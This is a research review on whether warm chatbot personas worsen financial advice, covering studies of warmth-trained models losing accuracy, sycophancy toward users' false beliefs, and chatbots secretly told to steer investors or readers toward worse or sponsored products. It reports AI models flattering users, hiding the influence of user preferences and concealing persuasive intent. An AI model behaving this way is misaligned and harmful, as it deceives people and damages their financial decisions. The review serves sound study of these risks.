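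Giving a language model a personality and letting it write freely makes it harder to isolate the effect of tone. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), an advisor's personality affected how useful its advice was, so any difference in people's choices could have come from what it recommended rather than its tone.

Researchers can hold financial advice constant and measure what people do with it. In *Institutional Legitimacy as a Heuristic for Following Digital Financial Advice*, Jonaityte (2026) gave about 400 people standardised advice in an interactive portfolio task. She varied whether the advice came from a bank or an independent advisor and whether it carried a disclaimer, then measured how far each person's portfolio differed from the recommended one. One way to measure this is to add up the gaps between the recommended and chosen percentages.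 Someone advised to hold 60% shares and 40% bonds who chose half of each would be 20 points away. The same task could compare warm and plain versions of the advice, equal in length, and include some clearly wrong recommendations.

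## Does a warm persona make the advice itself worse?

Experiments that hold the advice constant show how a friendly tone affects readers, but they can't detect an effect on the advice itself. In a deployed chatbot, the same model produces the greeting, the figures and the recommendation, so training or instructions that make it friendlier can also change what it recommends.

A warm persona can leave people worse off if it makes them follow more advice and also makes that advice less accurate. In the earlier example, with gains of £100 and losses of £300, a warm tone raised the share of advice people followed from 60% to 75%, which improved their average result from £12 to £15 when the advisor was right 80% of the time. If the persona also cut the advisor's accuracy to 72%, each piece of advice people followed would lose them £12 on average, and their average result would fall to −£9.

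### Five models trained to be friendlier

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher measured how training a model to sound warm affects its answers. They started with 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They compared a random 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. They then used the rewritten conversations to fine-tune, or further train, five existing models: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

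Each original model and its warm version then answered the same questions on trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine. The warm versions had higher error rates on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points after the researchers controlled for model and task. In a plain-language summary with the same title, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm one might call it "an interesting response".

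Other accounts give larger figures. In Oxford's press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write that warm training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", and the paper's abstract reports error rates rising by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the averages in the paper are below or near the bottom of that range. Percentages and percentage points are also easy to confuse. If a model's error rate rose 7.4 points, from 20% to 27.4%, the model would be about 9% less accurate but make 37% more errors.

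The researchers next added a sentence about the user to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, the gap narrowed to 5.24 points. Mentioning how much was at stake left it almost unchanged, at 7.42. People who ask about money because they are in trouble may well mention being unhappy, so the sadness result is the most worrying for a financial chatbot.

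To test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, some questions also included a false belief, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate on these questions was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. The gap was already 6.8 points on questions with neither, so about 4 of the 11 points reflect a greater readiness to agree.

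Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the new examples contain. To test whether this explained the warm models' errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. They also made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was significant in 79% of the conditions tested. The warm replies were shorter on average, but controlling for length only reduced the warm models' rise in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

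A bank could easily miss the problem if it ran only standard tests on its new persona. The warm models scored about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often.

None of the tasks was financial, and warmth may harm some of the abilities needed for financial advice more than others. The mathematics results suggest that a warm model could still calculate loan interest correctly, but the trivia and medical results suggest that it might misremember a tax rule. It is harder to predict whether it would recommend a worse portfolio, because all four tests had clear right answers and portfolio advice often doesn't. The models are also old, and commercial developers may train theirs more carefully. Still, Ibrahim and colleagues note that the problem has already appeared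 in a real product, and that a major provider withdrew a personality update over concerns about sycophancy.

### Was warmth the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that the experiment needed another control, with models trained on the same conversations but with the original replies unchanged. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models on either the original replies or warm versions. The table averages their results on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, three of the subjects in the Nature paper.

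| Model | Before training | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 62% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 54% | 58% |

Most of the loss happened without any added warmth. Warm replies lowered Llama's and Qwen's scores by another point or two, which could be chance, and DeepSeek did better with warm replies than with the originals. Shi and colleagues blame a mismatch between the training, which used long, casual conversations, and the tests, which asked single factual questions.

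The cold models in the Nature paper are evidence against this account, because they too were trained on those conversations and lost little or no accuracy. However, they were the three largest of the five models, while Shi and colleagues trained only small ones, on about ten times as many conversations. Small models may be easier to damage. The cold style could also have helped accuracy by being direct, in which case comparing warm with cold would overstate how much warmth reduces accuracy relative to an ordinary tone. Neither paper trained the same model on original, warm and cold replies, which would distinguish between these explanations.

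The effect of sadness is uncertain too. Shi and colleagues placed questions in sad, angry, happy or desperate messages and found that emotion made their models more honest and slightly less sycophantic, but made most of them worse at medical reasoning. The untrained Llama sometimes sent people with emotional medical questions to crisis-support services instead of answering.

### The extroverted financial advisor

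One experiment has compared personas in a financial advisor that wrote its own advice. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi and colleagues built two advisors on Llama-3.1 8B, instructing one to be extroverted and the other to be conscientious. After exclusions, the sample was 31 people from a university, who each used both advisors in random order.

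Each participant read a short story about an invented investor, such as a cautious one who wanted steady dividends, and answered the advisor's questions as that person rather than as themselves. The advisor then discussed four companies with them, one at a time, and they ranked the four by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had already scored each company by how many of the investor's three preferences it met.

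The researchers compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. For four companies with no ties, it is

*ρ* = 1 − (Σ*d*²)/10,

where *d* is the difference between a company's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings score 1, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8, and random rankings average 0. Participants averaged 0.122 with the extroverted advisor and 0.26 with the conscientious one. Neither did much to help people find suitable companies, and the extroverted one was barely better than guessing.

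Yet participants were more willing to use the extroverted advisor (5.46 against 4.89 on a seven-point scale, p = .005). Emotional trust did not differ significantly overall, and was higher for the extroverted advisor only among participants whose preferences both advisors had captured correctly (5.24 against 4.71, p = .034). This subgroup result is weak because the researchers made 14 comparisons between the two personas.

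The personas also changed what the advisors told people. The extroverted advisor used more positive words, while the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words. The instruction that made the extroverted advisor cheerful also made its account of the risks one-sided. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that it dwelt on a company's strengths and passed over serious drawbacks.

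Yazan and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that people trust an extroverted advisor more "despite objectively worse guidance". The evidence is thinner than that. The paper reports no significance test of the difference between the personas' rankings. If everyone had ranked the companies at random, the standard error of that difference would be about

√(2/(3 × 31)) ≈ 0.15,

treating the two sets of rankings as independent. The observed difference was 0.14, so it could easily be chance.

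Even if the difference is real, warmth might not be the cause. The instructions made the extroverted advisor outgoing and agreeable, but also low in conscientiousness. The other advisor was high in conscientiousness and in neuroticism, a tendency to worry. An advisor told to be careless and untroubled might well leave out the drawbacks, however friendly it was. A better test would change only the friendliness. It would also use a newer model, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama is far weaker than the chatbots people now consult about money.

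### Agreeing with the customer

Flattery may be a more direct danger than a friendly tone, because a sycophantic advisor endorses the plan the customer already has. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their lives, 11% of them about personal finance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of all the conversations. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back against Claude's view, twice as high as when the user did not. One of Anthropic's examples of sycophancy is telling someone that an expensive purchase is "a great investment in yourself".

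Pressure can also change a model's answers to factual questions about finance. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on questions about company filings. In one version, the user rejected the model's answer and proposed a wrong one. In another, the prompt included invented user beliefs and preferences that conflicted with the right answer. The researchers, who work for the AI company Writer, also tried having another model filter out these preferences first. The table shows the share of correct answers from four of the models.

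| Model | No pressure | User proposes a wrong answer | Conflicting preferences | Conflicting preferences, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 87% | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 69% | 55% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 24% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 66% | 32% | 65% |

GPT-5.2 completely resisted open disagreement but lost 38 points when it knew the user's preferences. The models often didn't mention that the preferences had influenced them. A bank's assistant that remembers its customers would have this kind of information about all of them. However, the researchers designed the preferences to mislead, so ordinary customer records should do less damage. They also didn't vary how friendly the models were.

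Whether sycophancy leads people into worse decisions is a separate question. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) has the best evidence on it. The researchers gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, which included dividing money between savings and a share fund, choosing between a payment now and a larger one in a week, and estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a chatbot instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

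The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% favoured the user's leaning, and the figure for the more sycophantic version was 77%. If people had taken this at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have moved further apart. They moved closer together. Let *b*₁ be the chatbot's effect on the choices of people leaning towards a higher number, and *b*₂ its effect on those leaning towards a lower one. The change in the gap between the two groups, in standard deviations, was

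*b*₁ − *b*₂ = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216.

Without a chatbot the gap was 1.03, so talking to the chatbot narrowed it by about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the gap to widen. The effect was no different for financial tasks than for others.

On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, so it seems to have given them useful information along with the flattery. Accuracy matters here because a smaller gap isn't always an improvement, since some people were already leaning the right way. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by only 0.03, which was indistinguishable from no effect. Extra sycophancy therefore removed most of the chatbot's moderating influence, though it did not drive people to extremes.

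The details support separating tone from content. The gap narrowed less when a larger share of the chatbot's arguments favoured the user's leaning. Flattery, the part of sycophancy closest to tone, was the weakest of the three predictors the researchers measured. However, the conversations lasted at most four minutes and concerned small sums. Someone who has spent months planning to buy a flat may be more eager for agreement than someone asked to lean one way or the other.

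### Do people want to be flattered?

If customers prefer flattery, firms have a reason to supply it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

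Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports similar results from research published in *Science* on personal disputes. Participants preferred sycophantic models even when their advice was bad. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) separates agreement from friendly phrases such as "I'm here for you". The phrases affected how people saw the chatbot but not how they judged the dispute, while agreement affected both.

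Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for extra flattery. Their participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with the other results because the ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic. People may like agreement only up to a point, and today's products may already be near that point. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, all were sycophantic on average, but models had not become more so since 2024.

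Sycophancy might persist even if nobody wanted it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) offers an economic theory that it arises because people check an answer less when it confirms what they already think. Suppose an advisor doesn't know whether a client's favourite fund is cheap, and either answer has a 50% chance of being wrong. If the client checks 20% of the answers she likes and 80% of those she doesn't, the advisor has a 10% chance of being caught in a mistake after saying "yes" and a 40% chance after saying "no". An advisor who is penalised only for the mistakes people notice will learn to agree. The same could happen to a chatbot whose developer trains it on users' complaints.

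### Can a chatbot be warm and accurate?

A model can in principle be both warm and accurate, but Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that training makes this difficult. People often soften or withhold unwelcome truths to be kind, so friendly language and agreement tend to occur together in human writing. People who rate replies during training may also score pleasant answers above correct ones.

Telling a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, gives mixed results. In the Nature experiments, this had smaller and less consistent effects than fine-tuning, but performance still fell by as much as 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when users stated false beliefs. Shi and colleagues found that a general instruction to be warm cut GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided this loss and produced the highest trivia score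 of any prompt they tried. No prompt eliminated sycophancy, and even with the best one, GPT-4o-mini sided with the user in 89% of the test questions.

Better training examples may help more. Shi and colleagues made a second set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, again with warm replies. Models trained on these lost, on average, a point or less of accuracy on trivia, misconceptions and medicine. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can learn a warm tone without forgetting facts. It isn't conclusive, because practice on similar questions could have raised scores enough to hide a loss caused by the warm tone, and Shi and colleagues didn't train a model on the same examples in a neutral tone for comparison.

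The warm training also made all three models less honest. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Llama's score fell from 50% to 27%, DeepSeek's from 68% to 55% and Qwen's from 31% to 22%. When the researchers matched the tone to the subject, with direct replies for mathematics and warm ones for emotional support, Llama's and DeepSeek's scores fell less and Qwen's rose to 51%. Matching the tone also reduced sycophancy, but Llama still resisted the user's view in fewer than 10% of cases.

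Rewarding empathy directly seems to bring back the conflict between warmth and accuracy. In a single trial, Shi and colleagues trained one small model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its replies. They based the scores mainly on empathy. The model became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest. They propose rewarding empathy and correctness together, but have not tested this.

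Anthropic's results with larger commercial models are more encouraging. It trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented conversations about relationships in which users pushed back, and scored the replies against its written principles for Claude. In a stress test based on real conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects. Anthropic says it can't attribute the change to this training because much else differed between the versions. It also did not report whether Opus 4.7 was as warm.

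A model could score well on a sycophancy test by becoming cold. *FIGS* (2026) therefore scores a model's empathy separately from whether it gives in to pressure. The paper tested eight widely used models in long conversations and concludes that balancing truth and warmth remains an open challenge.

Finance makes that balance harder because customers mix subjects in their messages. Shi and colleagues assigned one tone to each source of questions, so a model learned to be direct about mathematics and warm about distress. Someone who writes that she has lost her job, feels ashamed and plans to put her redundancy pay into one company's shares needs both directness and warmth in the same reply.

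## How far can a chatbot steer an investment choice, and is warmth the reason?

A friendly persona may unintentionally make a chatbot's advice worse, but a firm can also do so deliberately. For example, a bank can instruct its chatbot to recommend the fund that earns the bank more. Human advisors have long faced the same conflict of interest. Greubel and colleagues cite a study of Indian life insurance by Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, in which agents on commission recommended dominated policies, and Egan's research on brokers who gained by promoting the more expensive of two otherwise identical securities. Advisors don't always realise that their advice is bad. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero found that some buy the same costly products for themselves.

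### How can one fund always be worse?

Greubel and colleagues gave each of their two funds one low fee and one high fee, so that the choice looked like a trade-off when it wasn't. If one fund had been cheaper on both fees, nearly everyone would have chosen it and advice would have made little difference.

Some invented fees show how this works. Fund A charges £1 for each purchase and takes 5% of the final value, while fund B charges £3 and takes 2%. Both track the same index. Someone who pays in £*x* a month ends up with

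A: (*x* − 1) × 0.95 × *G*

B: (*x* − 3) × 0.98 × *G*

where *G* is what £1 invested every month would have grown to before the final fee. Because *G* is the same for both funds, the market affects how much they pay out but not which pays more. Fund A is better when 0.95(*x* − 1) is greater than 0.98(*x* − 3), which means that *x* must be less than

1.99/0.03 ≈ £66.

After fees and before any growth, a contribution of £50 a month leaves £46.55 in fund A or £46.06 in fund B. A contribution of £100 a month leaves £94.05 in fund A or £95.06 in fund B. The better fund therefore depends on the size of the contribution, but not on the market or the investor's attitude to risk.

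In the experiment, 2,300 investors recruited online received 100 units in each of six periods. They decided once how much to put into a fund each period, and saw the exact fees only afterwards. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, while fund B charged 6 units and 3%, so A was cheaper for investments below 66.7 units per period and B was cheaper above that. Most investors then discussed the choice of fund with an advisor.

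### Steering in both directions

The researchers randomly chose which fund each chatbot would promote, and told it to steer undecided investors towards that fund without revealing the instruction. GPT-5 mini, the model behind the chatbots, could give good advice. When the researchers asked it neutrally which fund was better, it was right in 99% of 1,000 test cases.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the percentage who did so after talking to each kind of advisor.

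| Advisor | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the dominated fund | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Human who reported working as a financial advisor | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

These figures can also show how well people told the better fund from the dominated one. With the first chatbot, 87.2% chose the fund it promoted when that was the better one, and 65.6% when it was the dominated one, a gap of 21.6 points. Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund and 36.3% the dominated one, a gap of 27.4 points. The chatbot therefore made people much more likely to choose whichever fund it promoted, and slightly worse at telling the two funds apart.

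If such a chatbot promotes the better fund with probability *p*, it raises the share of good choices when 23.6*p* is greater than 29.3(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 55%. A bank that promoted whichever fund earned it more could easily fall below that figure.

The stakes were very low. For someone who invested all 100 units each time, the dominated fund paid out about 2% less, or about 6 pence on average. Investors had little reason to check the fees carefully, and might resist the chatbot more if they were choosing a pension. But 2% of a £50,000 pension is £1,000, and people may overlook a loss that large when it appears as a small difference in percentage fees.

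Among investors who put in 67 units or more, for whom fund B was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only 48.4% did when the chatbot promoted fund A. Much of this group's success without advice may have been luck. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many investors simply chose the fund with the lower percentage fee, which was B, and without advice 72% of those who should have chosen fund A also picked B. The researchers also question whether financial literacy alone can protect people from biased advice, though it did offer some protection. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, each extra correct answer on a four-question financial literacy test was associated with a 5-percentage-point higher chance of choosing the better one.

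### Does it help to reveal the conflict of interest?

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant represented the bank and would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. Greubel and colleagues expected this to make investors more sceptical, but the bank's chatbot steered them about as much as the first chatbot did. When it promoted the dominated fund, the share of investors who chose the better fund was 0.8 percentage points higher than with the first chatbot. The standard error was 4.0 points, so the disclosure could have raised that share by as much as 9 points or lowered it by as much as 7.

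The test has two weaknesses. Investors did not know how large the bonus was (£2.50) or which fund would trigger it, so they could not tell which way the advice might be biased. The researchers also introduced the bank and its bonus together. If people trust a bank's chatbot more than an anonymous one, that trust could have hidden some of the disclosure's effect.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a much more specific disclosure. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were designated as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, and 22.4% of them chose a sponsored book. The rest talked to one of five leading language models. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every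 book neutrally, 26.8% chose a sponsored one. When it tried to persuade them to choose a sponsored book, 61.2% did.

Another group talked to a persuasive chatbot but was warned that it would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. Of this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points fewer than in the group without labels. The difference was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 12 points. The version with labels also ran two weeks after the one without, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

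Few people noticed the persuasion. Without a label, 22.3% reported any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, it persuaded fewer people (40.7% chose a sponsored book), but fewer also reported bias (14.6%).

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1. About a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot. The fall was just as large among those who had already seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but did not apply them to what the chatbot told them.

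The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were probably no worse than the others, unlike a dominated product. The experiment therefore measures influence rather than harm. But like Greubel's results and those from Hildebrand and Bergner's disclaimer, its results give little support to the idea that people follow a friendly chatbot because they think it has no motive to mislead them.

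### Friendliness or argument?

Greubel and colleagues told all their chatbots to sound friendly and natural and to answer in at most three short sentences. Tone therefore can't explain why people favored whichever fund their chatbot promoted. A friendly tone could still have made both promotions more effective, but measuring that effect would require a comparison with a plain-spoken chatbot.

The conversations left little time for rapport. Investors most often sent a single message, and few sent more than three. They sent about as many messages to human advisors as to chatbots, so the chatbots' greater influence did not come from longer conversations.

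The researchers also used software to score the advisors' language, including how positive its tone was on a scale from 0 to 100. Investors were about 2 percentage points more likely to choose the promoted fund when the advisor's tone score was 10 points higher. But human advisors had a more positive tone on average than the chatbots, and they persuaded investors less often. In the 1,644 conversations that the software could fully score, investors chose the promoted fund 12.2 percentage points more often with chatbots than with humans. Controlling for tone and the other language measures widened the gap to 14.4 percentage points. Positive language therefore can't explain the chatbots' lead. It is only a rough measure of warmth, however, because the software counts praise for a fund the same as kindness to the investor.

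Most advisors, both chatbot and human, made a clear recommendation. Chatbots mentioned fees in 90.8% of conversations and humans in 80.5%. Differences in the types of argument they used did not explain the gap either. Each fund had one low fee, so an advisor could make an honest-sounding case for either fund by focusing on its low fee.

An overall rating of persuasiveness came closest to explaining the gap. GPT-5 mini rated each conversation from 1 to 9 without being told whether the advisor was human. The chatbots averaged 6.22 and the humans 4.73. Controlling for this score reduced the gap in success from 12.2 points to 2.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Controlling for the language measures as well left a gap of 6.3 points. Greubel and colleagues tentatively conclude that the chatbots argued more persuasively.

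GPT-5 mini rated advice that it had written itself, but this is probably not a serious problem, since Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. A more important limitation is that the researchers' instructions listed tone and emotional appeal, along with reasoning and clarity, as things that could make advice persuasive. A high persuasiveness score could therefore partly reflect warmth, and the analysis can't separate the two.

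Salvi and colleagues found that their chatbots were most successful in conversations where they attached caveats to the unsponsored books or described them in a flat, perfunctory way. They also tended to do better when they adapted the pitch to the reader. Superlatives and emotional language were not associated with success, but the chatbots used them for almost every sponsored book, which left too little variation to detect an effect. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the associations may not be causal. A financial chatbot could do the same in any tone, by dwelling on the risks of a cheap fund and barely mentioning those of an expensive one.

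### Do people follow AI more than human advisors?

Greubel's human advisors also had an incentive to persuade, earning £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. Yet when promoting the dominated fund, the bank's chatbot reduced the share of good choices by 13.6 percentage points more than untrained humans did. Professional advisors' influence was closer to that of the chatbots, and with only 200 investors in that group, the remaining difference for the dominated fund could be due to chance. The researchers recruited the groups on different days, and more of the investors with untrained human advisors were European, but adjusting for such differences changed the results very little.

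In three experiments with 1,176 participants and real incentives, Merkle (2025, *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*) also found that people followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's, and were more satisfied with them. But when they could choose their advisor, most chose the professional. Merkle suggests that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. Seeing how investments were doing along the way weakened the preference for AI because it distracted people from the quality of the advice.

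By contrast, Money Management's *Do consumers trust AI generated advice* describes an experiment in which the average investor moved away from a forecast from AI, although women seemed to move towards it.

Adding a human to AI advice can make people more likely to follow it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a large German savings bank in which 130 customers decided whether to invest in each of ten personal loans. They had €100 for each loan, and a lottery determined whose decisions would count for real money. Customers decided first on their own and then again after receiving a recommendation. Some were told that it came from an AI, some that it came from a banker working with an AI, and some that it came from a banker, with no mention of the AI that had helped.

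On the four loans where all three sources gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched it 79.2% of the time when a banker worked with the AI and 68.3% of the time when the AI worked alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the banker's involvement raised agreement by 15.5 points. The advice was equally accurate with or without a banker, with seven of the ten recommendations right in each case.

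Customers also didn't follow a banker working with AI any more than one who seemed to be working alone. This suggests that they valued the human's involvement rather than the combination of two kinds of expertise. In a follow-up online experiment, Yang and colleagues found no sign that people expected better advice when a human was involved. They attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust, which corresponds to affective trust. The effect was larger for riskier loans, as the *Money Doctors* theory would predict if a trusted advisor makes clients less anxious.

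An experiment by Hermann and Alberhasky, with 376 participants and real funds from the investment firm Fidelity, fits this account. Dolan reports that people were more willing to follow their romantic partner, or a partner who had used AI, than an AI alone. Affective trust again mattered most. People may therefore follow advice partly because they feel that someone cares about them. But these experiments created that feeling by involving a person, so they don't show that a chatbot could create it with kind words.

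The Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian financial regulator, found less difference between sources. Its *OSC study examines role of artificial intelligence in retail investing* explains that participants received a suggestion for investing an imaginary $20,000 and were told it came from a human, an AI tool, or a human using an AI tool. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Are Canadians ready to trust AI with their investments?* reports that people followed the suggestion most closely when it came from a human using an AI tool, though not by a clear margin. Wealth Professional's *Could AI be your next investment advisor?* reports no significant preference between AI and human advice. Because no real money was involved, people may have given the source little thought.

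Separating the source of advice from its wording resolves some of the disagreement. Yang's experiment and the Ontario experiment mainly changed who people thought was advising them, and found either a preference for human involvement or little difference. In Greubel's experiment, the chatbots and humans wrote their own advice, and the chatbots were more persuasive. People may therefore feel slightly more comfortable with a human advisor but still find AI-written advice more convincing. That would also explain why most of Merkle's participants chose the professional, while those who received ChatGPT's recommendations were more likely to follow them.

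### Trusting the AI more and doing the same

A chatbot can also make a much better impression than a human without changing what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity that fights malaria. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without a discussion. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money.

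Participants found ChatGPT much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by about 0.9 standard deviations on both measures. Yet they donated an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and none of these differences in donations was statistically significant.

The most likely reason is that the two kinds of advisor gave similar recommendations. When they suggested an amount, ChatGPT averaged £36.70 and the humans averaged £35.90. When the researchers asked the model directly what to do with the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials, so it seems to have adjusted its advice to each participant. Human advisors affirmed participants' plans in 47% of conversations. ChatGPT did so in 87%, which left it little opportunity to change people's minds, however much they trusted it.

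Greubel's chatbots, by contrast, were instructed to promote one option whatever the investor thought. The difference between the two studies suggests that what a chatbot is instructed to do matters more than how much people like it. The decisions also differed, since participants probably already had a view about giving to charity, but few investors could have had one about the fees of two invented funds.

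### When the friendship is part of a fraud

In romance-baiting fraud, criminals spend weeks building a warm relationship with someone online before steering them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared people's trust in a human and an AI correspondent in a controlled study. For a week, 22 participants exchanged friendly, non-romantic messages with both, believing both were people. At the end, each correspondent asked them to install a harmless app.

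Participants trusted the AI correspondent more than the human one (p = 0.007). Ten of the 22 participants (46%) installed the app the AI suggested, and four (18%) installed the one the human suggested. But the AI and the human recommended different apps, one for productivity and one for puzzles, so some participants may have just preferred the productivity app. The human correspondents were university recruits with six hours of training, and nobody risked any money.

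Some participants described the AI correspondent as caring and a good listener, which fits the idea that warmth built the trust. But they also sent it most of their messages, so the greater contact could have contributed too. Gressel and colleagues did not test a less friendly version. Because participants believed they were talking to a person, the results don't apply directly to a bank's chatbot that identifies itself as AI.

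AI may also make fraud more effective even without a long relationship between scammer and victim. The Ontario Securities Commission's *OSC research finds AI-enhanced scams pose significant risk to investors* reports that participants in an investing simulation put 22% more into AI-enhanced scams than into conventional ones, though that figure doesn't isolate the effect of warmth either.

### How much of the steering is due to warmth?

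Salvi's experiment gives one estimate of how much conversation alone affects choices. People chose sponsored books 4.4 points more often with a neutral chatbot than with a search page, a difference that could be chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade them added another 34.4 points. People rated the chats a better experience than the search page, so a more pleasant way of shopping changed their choices little, if at all. However, the instruction to persuade also made the chatbots' language more emotional, which could account for some of the 34.4 points.

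How much of the effect of Greubel's chatbot came from warmth depends on which experiment on tone one applies. In Yazan's general-knowledge experiment, a warm tone multiplied the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer by about 2.05. If warmth had the same effect here, a plain chatbot promoting the dominated fund would have persuaded about 48% of investors instead of 65.6%. The share choosing the better fund would have fallen by about 12 points instead of 29, so warmth would account for more than half of the harm.

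In the flood-barrier experiment, by contrast, the chatbot's warmth had no significant effect on people's decisions. This experiment is the closer comparison to Greubel's, because both chatbots argued for a particular choice rather than answering factual questions. It suggests that warmth accounts for little of the steering, and that a bank's chatbot could persuade many customers to buy the worse fund even without friendly phrases.

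## What is known about borrowing, credit decisions and debt?

A borrower has less control than an investor, who can ignore a chatbot's recommendation and buy another fund. The lender decides whether to lend, how much and at what price. A borrower can rely too much on the lender's software without asking it for advice, for example by accepting a refusal she should have challenged. The chatbot may also represent the lender, whose interests conflict with hers over fees and repayment. If she urgently needs rent money, she has little time to check what it tells her.

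Borrowers also find costs hard to compare. In an online experiment, the FCA found that people poorly understood the annual percentage rate (APR), the standard measure of a loan's yearly cost, and how a loan's length affects its total cost. Many assumed that a lower APR meant a lower total cost, which can be wrong. On a £1,000 loan with equal monthly instalments, a borrower pays about £102 in interest at an APR of 20% over one year, but about £231 at 15% over three years. A chatbot that praised the second loan for its lower rate would appeal to an assumption many borrowers already make.

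### Sales calls from a machine

In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a structured sales call from a voice bot or a human worker. The calls offered borrowers an attractive loan renewal, according to *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). When customers did not know that the caller was a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers did and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When they learned this before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

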